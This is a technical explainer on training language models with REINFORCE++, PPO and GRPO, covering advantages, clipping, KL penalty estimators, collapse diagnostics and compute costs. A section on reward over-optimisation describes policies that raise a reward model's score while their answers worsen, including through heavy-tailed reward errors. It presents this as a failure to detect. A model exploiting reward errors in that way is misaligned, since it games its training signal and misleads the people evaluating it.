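REINFORCE++ divides every response's advantage by nearly the same number, so in large batches its expected update points almost exactly in the direction that raises the average reward. Whether raising the average reward is the better goal depends on the rewards. It probably is with Bradley–Terry rewards, because the size of the difference between two rewards is meaningful.

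### Is it PPO without a critic?

PPO without a critic at $\lambda = 1$ matches the plain variant better than the variant with baseline, which Hu and colleagues describe as its equivalent. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantage for a token is the plain variant's $A_t$ minus the critic's prediction $V(s_t)$, so setting $V(s_t)$ to zero everywhere gives the plain variant's formula. Many PPO implementations then normalise advantages over the batch, as the plain variant does.

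The variant with baseline replaces the critic's predictions with the group's mean reward and moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. Dividing by the standard deviation of the centred rewards also cancels the factor $(G-1)/G$ from the group mean if all groups have the same size $G$.

Both variants of REINFORCE++ give every token in a response the same advantage, apart from the KL penalty in the plain variant, so neither can distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a response as a good critic can. In the earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that this limits performance compared with PPO, especially when rewards are sparse or delayed.

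The KL penalty creates another small difference. In the plain variant, the first token's advantage includes the penalties for every token in the response, while the last token's includes only its own. If the penalties over a response add up to 0.5, the first token's advantage before normalisation is about 0.5 lower than the last token's, however good the response is. PPO can remove this trend because its critic can learn to predict it, whereas subtracting a single batch average shifts every token's advantage by the same amount and leaves the trend in place.

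### The advantage of tokens before the last

An appendix to the ninth version contradicts the method's formula. Hu and colleagues state there that the advantage is zero for every token except the last, which receives the normalised reward. They describe this as standard practice in preference training.

Take a five-token response with a reward of 1, and suppose that the KL penalties on its tokens, already multiplied by $\beta$, are 0.01, 0.03, 0, −0.01 and 0.02. Before normalisation, the two descriptions give:

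| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward placed on the token, including the KL penalty | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Advantage from the formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Advantage according to the appendix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

As the appendix describes it, training would directly change only the probability of the last token, which is usually the end-of-response marker rather than part of the answer.

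The advantages described in the appendix are probably rewards. PPO also places the reward model's score on the last token, but summing the rewards from each token onwards then passes the score to every token. The simplest critic-free code does this in one step. Lambert subtracts the batch's average reward from each response's reward and multiplies the result by the response's summed log-probability, so every token in the response gets the same advantage.

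A developer should therefore follow the formula. To check an implementation, they need only print the advantages of one short response before normalisation. With the KL penalty set to zero, all the response's tokens should have the same advantage.

### Choosing between the variants

Hu and colleagues recommend the variant with baseline for complex tasks and for tasks where many samples carry no information, such as problems that take several rounds of tool use. They left the plain variant out of their tool-use experiment because they found that subtracting the group mean was crucial for stable training there.

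If, for example, 30% of the responses in a batch earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the plain variant gives every wrong response an advantage of −0.65, including responses to problems the policy cannot solve at all. Those responses contain no evidence about how to do better, so they only add noise, whereas with the group baseline their advantage is zero.

The authors recommend the plain variant when it is hard to get rewards for several continuations from the same point, as with reward models that score individual steps or sampling in real time. An assistant that learns from live users, for instance, normally gets one rating for the one reply each user saw. In ordinary preference training, the reward model can score as many responses to a prompt as the policy writes, so the group baseline is the better starting point unless covering more prompts matters more than the extra noise.

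Hu and colleagues also advise using symmetric rewards with the plain variant, such as −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. For the variant with baseline, they consider either these or rewards of 0 and 1 suitable. The formulas give little support for this distinction, because subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives exactly the same advantages whether each reward is $r$ or $2r - 1$, which maps 0 and 1 to −1 and 1. Without that normalisation the choice would matter, because wrong answers with a reward of 0 would contribute nothing to the update.

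In the plain variant, switching from rewards of 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. This variant includes the penalty in the reward before normalising, so doubling the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who makes the switch needs to double $\beta$ to keep the same balance. The benefit that the authors attribute to symmetric rewards may partly come from the weaker penalty.

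The same dependence makes it risky to copy a value of $\beta$ from one variant or library to another. For the variant with baseline, the ninth version of the paper puts the KL penalty in a separate loss term, which the batch standard deviation doesn't affect. ModelScope's ms-swift puts the penalty in the reward, where it is divided by that standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same $\beta$ is roughly twice as strong in ms-swift as in the paper's version.

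## Limiting each update and recognising a failing run

The advantages determine which responses become more probable. Four settings control how far the policy moves. The learning rate, the number of updates per batch and the clipping range limit the movement within one batch, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

### Learning rate and updates per batch

Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. One step therefore moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, which is common for language models, a weight can move by at most about 0.001 over 1,000 steps.

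Adam also largely cancels any constant factor in the advantages, such as the $(G-1)/G$ that comes from subtracting the group mean. The factor still matters if the loss has another term that doesn't share it, such as a separate KL penalty. The drawback of this rescaling is that if reward differences fade during training, the noise left in the gradient still produces nearly full-sized steps.

A low learning rate is not enough to keep a run stable. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 1,460 mathematics problems as the critic experiments described earlier. All of the problems were solvable, so a sound method should have approached full reward. With four gradient steps per batch, training collapsed under methods that corrected for the importance ratio but had no clipping or similar limit.

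A developer can get several updates from a batch by training on the same responses repeatedly, or by splitting the batch and using each part once. For example, splitting 256 prompts into parts of 64 gives four updates, and the last one uses responses from a policy three updates old.

With one update per batch, as in the main *DeepSeekMath* run, every importance ratio is still 1 when the code computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ then all reduce to a plain policy gradient and differ only in their advantages, their KL penalties and how they average the loss over tokens. Changing $\varepsilon$ does nothing, and a log with no clipped tokens is not evidence that the run is healthy.

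### Clipping in practice

With several updates per batch, the importance ratio multiplies the gradient to correct for the change in policy since sampling, and it also determines when clipping removes the gradient. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the correction and the clipping separately by removing one at a time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch. Removing the correction made almost no difference over 300 steps, while removing clipping made training unstable.

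Removing clipping had less effect on Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, than on GRPO. Dr. GRPO's final reward was 0.74 with both the correction and clipping, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GRPO depends more on clipping because the division enlarges the updates from groups with similar rewards. If so, GRPO should also need clipping in preference training, where scores within many groups differ only slightly.

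Clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Qi and colleagues give two examples, here with $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Outside the clipping range | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 |

Clipping stops the first change long before it is complete, even though the change would barely affect what the model writes. It allows the second, which takes away a fifth of the probability of a token that the model was almost certain to write.

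This is also why DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, but clipping never restrains a token at 0.9 because its limit would be 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1. Likely tokens can therefore keep gaining probability while unlikely ones cannot, which reduces the variety of the responses. The higher limit gives unlikely tokens slightly more room.

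Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with the absolute change in probability. Their method, DPPO, removes a token's gradient when its probability already differs from the sampling probability by more than a threshold $\delta$, usually 0.15 or 0.2, and the update would push it further away. A threshold of 0.15 blocks the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, but 0.2, which they used in most of their large runs, doesn't. A token whose probability starts below $\delta$ can also fall to zero without triggering the limit. A second version of DPPO uses a KL divergence instead of the absolute change.

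The DPPO experiments covered five configurations, using models with 8 and 30 billion parameters trained on mathematics. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with the higher clipping limit and finished ahead in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one. GRPO's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also became excessively high in all five. The higher limit, which was meant to keep entropy from falling too low, can therefore raise it too far.

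In a smaller experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qi and colleagues removed the clipping limits only for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1. Removing the upper limit kept entropy high but sped up learning only slightly. Removing the lower limit made early learning much faster, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both limits made training fast and stable.

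### Collapse with one update per batch

GRPO can collapse even with one update per batch, which avoids the problem of old samples. When Zhang and colleagues trained it this way on Countdown for 800 steps, reward improved at first and then crashed, while the policy drifted far from the reference model. With 16 updates per batch, GRPO remained stable for 800 steps and ended with a reward of 0.66. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ did not prevent the collapse with one update per batch, and reward fell to zero near step 900.

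That was the only coefficient they tried in this setting. In a related test without importance ratios or clipping, a sufficiently strong KL penalty did prevent collapse, so the result shows only that a very weak penalty can fail. Preference runs often use stronger penalties and stop sooner, both of which lower the risk.

Their own method, LGPO, leaves out every response whose average token log-probability exceeds −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86. It stayed stable with one update per batch. They justify it with a theorem about the smallest KL divergence caused by changing a probability $p$ by a small amount $\Delta$:

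$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

A given change in probability increases the KL divergence about 25 times as much at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. However, training changes probabilities through the network's output scores, or logits. If a token's logit changes by $h$, its probability changes by about $p(1-p)h$, so the KL divergence is about $p(1-p)h^2/2$. The same change in logit therefore affects the KL divergence least for near-certain tokens. Zhang and colleagues reply that Adam makes the size of an update largely independent of the gradient's size, but Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not each token's share of it.

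The ablations are better evidence than the theorem. Leaving out the same proportion of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Leaving out only high-probability responses with positive advantages also led to collapse. Updates that lower the probability of responses the model is confident in therefore seem to be an important cause of collapse.

Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They took a method that collapsed and blocked only updates with negative advantages on tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. This stabilised training, although it affected no more than 0.5% of updates. Using a threshold of 0.8 instead did not stabilise training.

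### Stale samples and software mismatch

Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two give slightly different probabilities because they round numbers and order calculations differently. The policy that generated the responses therefore differs slightly from the policy being trained, even before the first update.

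Write $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the probability computed by the sampling program and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the one that the training program computes with the same weights. The full importance ratio is a product of two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}.$$

A token's probability can differ between sampling and training because the model has been updated since sampling, and because the sampling and training programs compute probabilities differently. Many implementations recompute the old probabilities in the training program and clip only the change caused by updates, which hides the difference between the programs.

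Suppose that the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.10, the training program gives it 0.08, and its advantage is negative. Clipping against the training program's value lets the probability fall to 0.064, which is 36% below the sampling probability. Clipping against the sampling program's value sets the limit at 0.08, which the token has already reached, so the gradient is zero from the start.

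In tests by Qi and colleagues, methods that measured the limit from the recomputed probabilities collapsed as the gap between the two programs grew. DPPO also collapsed when they made it use the recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else. They recommend measuring the limit from the sampling program's probabilities, which also avoids an extra pass through the model.

Another common remedy is to cap large importance ratios to reduce noise, but in the same tests a cap of 3 made collapse come sooner. Qi and colleagues think the cap mostly affects unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so biases the gradient against them.

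Higher numerical precision addresses the cause of the mismatch between sampling and training more directly. FP16 stores three more binary digits of each number than BF16, the other common 16-bit format, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. Its range is narrower, so training needs extra care to avoid overflow. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, small numerical differences can also change which parts are used. Recording those choices during sampling and reusing them in training removes this source of mismatch.

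Stale samples are a separate problem. Sampling while the policy trains saves time, but some responses then come from a policy several updates old. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set how far sampling can lag behind training. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but two of the four penalties they tested, the forms that PPO and GRPO normally use, kept it stable with a $\beta$ of only 0.005.

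### A KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO and the plain variant of REINFORCE++ subtract the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline add it to the loss as a separate term. The placement affects more than the scale of $\beta$:

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| When the code computes it | Once, for the policy that sampled the batch | Again at every update |
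| Effect of advantage normalisation | Rescales the penalty with the reward | None |
| Effect of clipping | Can remove the penalty's gradient | Usually none |
| Later tokens' penalties | Count towards earlier tokens' advantages | Do not affect earlier tokens |

A penalty in the loss adjusts as the policy changes during a batch, and it still affects the update when all the rewards in a group are equal. However, the usual token-by-token penalty in the loss cannot discourage a token for leading to unusual text later on, whereas a penalty in the reward can.

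Moving GRPO's penalty into the reward without other changes would be risky, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. In the running example, the standard deviation for prompt A is 0.071, so the division would multiply any difference in penalty between two responses by 14. For prompt B, it would multiply the difference by only 1.4. The same $\beta$ would therefore restrain the policy much more strongly on prompts whose responses receive similar rewards.

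### Three estimators of the divergence

The exact KL divergence requires a sum over every possible response, so implementations estimate it from the tokens that the policy sampled. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, the three usual estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives "yes" 0.25 and "no" 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144.

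| Estimator | If the policy samples "yes" | If it samples "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right on average, but $k_3$ varies less and is never negative, so it is a good choice for reporting the divergence when the two models are close. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that training instead needs the right gradient.

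Differentiating the divergence itself gives

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + 1\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta\right].$$

The 1 disappears because probabilities sum to 1, as in the earlier proof about baselines. A correct penalty must therefore multiply $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by $k_1 = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting $k_1$ in the reward does this, because the policy gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by the reward.

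When the KL penalty is in the loss, the code differentiates the estimator instead. The derivative of $k_1$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero and doesn't depend on the reference model. The derivative of $k_2$ multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by the correct factor. The derivative of $k_3$ multiplies it by $1-u$, which is close to the correct factor only when $u$ is near 1.

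The next table applies this to the example, with a single weight for which $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". The last column gives results from Shah and colleagues, who trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model and an 8B Llama 3.1 model on MATH problems, using a leave-one-out baseline and several values of $\beta$.

| Penalty | Multiplier of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ | Expected gradient | Training |
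|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $-\log u$ | 0.275 (correct) | Stable |
| $k_2$ in the loss | $-\log u$ | 0.275 (correct) | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $1-u$ | 0.250 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 1 | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $u - 1 - \log u$ | 0.025 | Partial or complete collapse |

The policy uses "no" less often than the reference model, so the penalty in the reward should encourage "no". But $k_3$ is positive for both tokens, so subtracting it from the reward discourages "no" as well as "yes". If the policy gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gave each token 0.5, the expected gradient would have the wrong sign and would push the policy further from the reference model.

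GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss. Shah and colleagues explain its stability by showing that, at each token, it follows the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. This is also a reasonable measure of distance, but the stated objective uses the divergence in the opposite direction. The multiplier for $k_3$ never exceeds 1, even for a token that the policy has made far more likely than the reference model does. For a token at a hundredth of its reference probability, it is −99, compared with −4.6 for the correct multiplier. Such tokens are rarely sampled, but when they are, the penalty can produce large gradients.

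With $\beta = 0.05$, using the KL estimator $k_1$ in the reward gave better results than using $k_3$ in the loss. The average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training subject for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% respectively for the Llama model. But the same $\beta$ can constrain the policy by different amounts in the two setups, so a comparison at equal KL divergence would be needed to separate the effect of the penalty's form from that of its strength.

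Liu and colleagues compared penalties in the loss by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. Runs with $k_1$ were almost indistinguishable from runs without a penalty. The policy stayed closer to the reference model with $k_2$ than with $k_3$, and its rewards varied less. They prove that $k_2$ in the loss is equivalent to $k_1$ in the reward by treating the whole response as a single action. If the code computes $k_2$ for each token and adds the results, each token's gradient leaves out the penalties on later tokens, so the equivalence no longer holds for the whole response.

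These gradients all assume that the samples come from the current policy. When each batch is used for several updates, a penalty in the loss must also be multiplied by the importance ratio, which GRPO implementations usually omit. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the weights that each form of the penalty needs. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, multiplying a token's $k_1$ or $k_3$ by its importance ratio and differentiating the product gives an unbiased gradient of the divergence at that token.

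### Reward over-optimisation

A policy can raise its reward-model score while its answers get worse, a problem called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. It differs from the collapses above because the optimiser is working as intended.

Qi and colleagues ran preference training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

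| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

These figures are for step 150. By step 450 the reward model's score had risen from 36.7 to 45.2 for GRPO and from 51.3 to 70.3 for DPPO, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, so a developer who relied on reward alone would have chosen a worse model. DPPO's lead at step 150 may also partly reflect faster movement along the same path, since the methods were compared at equal steps, not at equal KL divergence. DPPO also earned the higher reward in two further preference runs, one with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but over-optimisation makes reward an unreliable measure.

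A KL penalty slows this process by making distance from the reference model costly. If training reached the exact optimum, $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ would be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability to the better one would help. The best possible policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For prompt B in the running example, the rewards of the best and worst responses differ by 2. At the optimum, the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's is 7.4 times its value in the reference model with $\beta = 1$, and nearly 500 million times with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore offers little protection if training goes on for long enough, and in practice stopping early protects the policy. Some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target.

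A low KL divergence doesn't rule out over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a bad response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, but the reward model scores it 100 and other responses about 0. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 1 to the average reward and only about 0.08 to the divergence. Clipping rewards to a fixed range limits this kind of gain, and reading the highest-scoring responses often reveals such errors.

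### Entropy collapse

Entropy falls when the policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Some decline is normal, because training is supposed to favour better responses. The decline becomes a collapse when the policy produces almost the same response every time and can no longer discover alternatives.

Responses usually lose variety because training repeatedly reinforces tokens that are already likely. In group methods, this loss then weakens the training signal, because similar responses get similar rewards.

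Raising the upper clipping limit can slow the decline in entropy, but only when each batch is used for several updates. LGPO kept entropy higher than GRPO did on Countdown and mathematics because it stops reinforcing responses that are already nearly certain. A stronger KL penalty also helps when the reference model's responses are varied enough.

Rising entropy can also be a warning. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues with 16 updates per batch, GRPO ended with higher entropy than LGPO (2.21 versus 0.80) and lower reward. An entropy curve is therefore most useful alongside the reward and a few sampled responses.

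### Likelihood displacement

Training can also make good responses less likely even though their advantages are positive. This effect, called *likelihood displacement*, is one possible explanation of how GRPO collapses. Good and bad responses to a prompt often share words, phrases and reasoning steps. When an update lowers the probability of the bad responses, it also lowers the probability of the parts they share with the good ones.

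GRPO's averaging over response length can directly make the opening of a good response less likely. Suppose a good response of 200 tokens and a bad one of 50 begin with the same sentence, and their advantages are +1 and −1. Each token in the shared sentence gets a weight of $1/200$ from the good response and $-1/50$ from the bad one, a total of −0.015, so the update lowers the sentence's probability. If every token had the same weight, the two contributions would cancel.

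Negative updates on bad responses can also make similar good responses less likely, because all responses depend on the same network weights. This process can reinforce itself. As good responses become less likely, the policy samples fewer of them and becomes less certain at each token. Gradients are larger on uncertain tokens, so further negative updates do more damage, until the text breaks down.

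The experiments on blocking negative updates fit this account, since a few large decreases in probability were enough to cause collapse. But they don't prove it, because a large negative update can damage the model without displacing good responses in the same group. Recording the log-probability of each above-average response before and after an update directly tests for displacement. If their average log-probability falls repeatedly, displacement is occurring. The first remedies are to give all tokens equal weight and to limit large decreases in probability.

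### Reading the signs together

The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, can shrink because the reward model no longer distinguishes between the policy's responses, even if the policy could still improve. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient for a prompt becomes small when the reward, including the KL penalty, varies little among those responses. GRPO hides this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so with GRPO that standard deviation is more useful to log.

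Once a run has collapsed, most of its curves look bad. The sign that appeared first is usually the best guide to the cause, so it helps to log all of these metrics from the start.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Most exposed method | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while outside judgements get worse | Reward over-optimisation | All three, and GRPO especially when scores nearly tie | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then raise $\beta$ or clip rewards |
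| KL divergence climbs without levelling off | Penalty too weak, or $k_1$ in the loss | Any method with one update per batch | Check the estimator, then raise $\beta$ or lower the learning rate |
| Entropy drops towards zero | Repeated reinforcement of likely tokens | GRPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline, which need varied responses | Raise the upper clipping limit, or $\beta$ if there is one update per batch |
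| Entropy rises and text becomes incoherent | Upper clipping limit too high, or large negative updates | GRPO | Lower the limit and block large falls in probability |
| Responses become much shorter early on | Critic started from a reward model | PPO | Pretrain the critic |
| Below-average responses keep getting longer | Loss divided by response length | GRPO, and PPO code that does the same | Divide by a constant |
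| Gradient norm spikes | Stale samples or software mismatch | All three | Compare the two programs' probabilities and reduce the delay |
| Gradient norm shrinks while quality stays flat | Rewards barely differ within prompts | PPO and REINFORCE++ (GRPO conceals it) | Change the prompts or improve the reward model |
| More groups have identical rewards | Prompts too easy or too hard | GRPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline | Replace those prompts |
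| Critic error rises or explained variance falls | Critic lags behind the policy | PPO | Update the critic more often |
| Above-average responses lose probability | Likelihood displacement | GRPO | Weight tokens equally and limit negative updates |

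## Counting samples, memory and compute

One method can need fewer updates than another and still use more responses, memory or GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). A fair comparison counts the resource that the developer is short of.

### Prompts, responses and updates

As described earlier, an update on 1,024 responses costs the same in tokens and reward evaluations whether they answer 1,024 prompts or 256. But the choice changes how many updates and responses one pass over a set of prompts takes:

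| | PPO or plain REINFORCE++, one response per prompt | GRPO or REINFORCE++ with baseline, $G = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per update | 1,024 | 256 |
| Updates in one pass over 20,000 prompts | 20 | 78 |
| Responses in that pass | 20,000 | 80,000 |

The figure of 20,000 prompts comes from a chat experiment by Hu and colleagues, who sampled one response per prompt for plain REINFORCE++ and four for GRPO. GRPO therefore learns from four times as many responses in one pass over the prompts, or sees a quarter as many prompts for the same number of responses. Prompts for preference training are usually easy to obtain, so it is normally fairer to compare the methods after equal numbers of responses.

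Counting updates can mislead, because a run with fewer updates may use more samples and take longer. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO. With 1,024 responses per update, the model reached their target of 77% on AIME after 120 updates, using 123,000 responses and taking 11.9 hours. With 16,384 responses per update, it needed only 12 updates but used 197,000 responses and took 14.7 hours on the same hardware.

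Sample counts often leave out some of the responses that a run generates. In their PPO experiments, Li and colleagues trained only the critic for the first 30 batches and left those 30,720 responses (1,024 per batch) out of the count. Their GRPO counts exclude the responses they filtered out because every response in the group had the same reward. ReMax, another method without a critic, generates a second response to each prompt and uses its reward only as a baseline, so it generates twice as many responses as it trains on.

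The number of reward evaluations normally equals the number of responses. It grows faster if a judge compares every pair of responses in a group. For 1,024 responses, that takes 1,536 comparisons in groups of 4 and 7,680 in groups of 16.

Token counts can also mislead if they include the prompt. *HybridFlow* (2024), which presents a system for preference training, includes prompt tokens when it reports speed in tokens per second. Its tests used prompts and responses of 1,024 tokens each, so the policy generated only half of the counted tokens. Processing a prompt is much faster than generating a response because a model can process all of the prompt's tokens at once.

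### Memory

A frozen network needs memory only for its weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter in a 16-bit format. A trained network commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A network with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 16 GB when frozen and 128 GB when trained.

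| Network | PPO | GRPO or REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Critic (trained) | 128 GB | – |
| Reward model (frozen) | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | 288 GB | 160 GB |

These totals apply when all the networks are the same size and training changes every weight of the policy and the critic. They exclude activations, the intermediate results that a network stores for computing gradients. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a study of how to reduce PPO's memory use, left training all the weights out of its experiments because it required too many resources.

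Changing the assumptions can remove most of the gap:

| Change | PPO | GRPO or REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit gradients (18 bytes per trained parameter) | 320 GB | 176 GB |
| Critic with 1 billion parameters | 176 GB | 160 GB |
| Critic that shares the policy's network | About 160 GB | 160 GB |
| Verifiable reward and no KL penalty | 256 GB | 128 GB |

*HybridFlow* used 32-bit gradients. A critic that shares the policy's network adds only an output layer, so it needs almost no extra memory, but both then have to learn with the same weights. A small separate critic avoids that conflict but may predict less accurately. With a verifiable reward and no KL penalty, training doesn't need the frozen reward and reference models, and PPO with a full-size critic needs twice as much memory as GRPO or REINFORCE++.

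Generation needs additional memory because the model stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. A typical 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and stores 1,024 numbers in each vector. At 2 bytes per number, that is about 0.13 MB per token. Writing 1,024 responses of 1,000 tokens at the same time would take about 134 GB, slightly more than the critic needs. If the critic occupies memory on the same processors during generation, fewer responses fit at once and generation slows down.

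### From arithmetic to GPU-hours

A critic adds less to the running time than to the memory. As a rule of thumb, a network performs 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and 4 more to compute gradients for it. Without a critic, each generated token requires about 12 operations per parameter: 2 for generation, 2 for the reward model, 2 for the reference model and 6 to train the policy. With one update per batch, a critic of the same size adds 6, a 50% increase.

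The increase in time is usually smaller because reading the weights from memory is what makes generation slow. The policy writes one token at a time, and the processor has to read the weights again for each one. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, estimate that generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours when they trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal.

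Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, give an idea of how much compute training the critic takes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with a frozen critic that also supplied the reward. This took 19% fewer GPU-hours than PPO with a trained critic, and the model scored higher. But the frozen critic came from an earlier PPO run that used about 560,000 scored responses, so a developer without such a critic would first have to train one.

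GPU-hours also depend on how busy the software keeps the processors. *OPPO* (2025) describes PPO's training step as a pipeline of generation, scoring and training, in which a few very long responses can delay the whole step. An estimate that counts only useful work omits this waiting time.

### How large a batch should be

Larger batches make gradient estimates less noisy and let the processors generate more responses per hour. Beyond some size, however, the remaining noise is so small that further responses barely improve the update. If $N$ is the number of responses needed to reach a target score and $q$ the number processed per hour, a run takes $T = N/q$ hours. Going from batch size 1 to batch size 2 therefore saves time only if

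$$\frac{q_2}{q_1} > \frac{N_2}{N_1}.$$

Li and colleagues measured both ratios for GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and the same hardware throughout. They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the change in batch size, except in the run in the last row:

| Responses per update | Learning rate ($\times 10^{-6}$) | Updates | Responses (thousands) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.71 | 200 | 102 | 13.6 |
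| 1,024 | 1.00 | 120 | 123 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 1.41 | 60 | 123 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 2.00 | 30 | 123 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 2.83 | 15 | 123 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 4.00 | 12 | 197 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 5.66 | 6 | 197 | 14.0 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 100 | 205 | 16.9 |

Going from 1,024 to 8,192 responses per update cut the time by 29%, while the total number of responses needed stayed about the same. Above 8,192, the model needed 60% more responses and the time saving disappeared. The run in the last row, which doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, needed 67% more responses and took 42% longer than the run with 1,024 per update.

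The response counts are only approximately equal, because Li and colleagues tested the model at widely spaced checkpoints. They also counted the retuned run with 2,048 responses per update as having reached the target at 76.7%.

In a separate PPO experiment with one response per prompt, an internal Tencent model learned about equally well per response with batches of 256 to 2,048, but not with 4,096. The two experiments used different models and data, so they don't show that GRPO tolerates larger batches than PPO. As batches grew, the policy's gradient norm fell roughly as expected if noise dominated it, while the critic's hardly changed. The best batch size may therefore differ between the policy and the critic.

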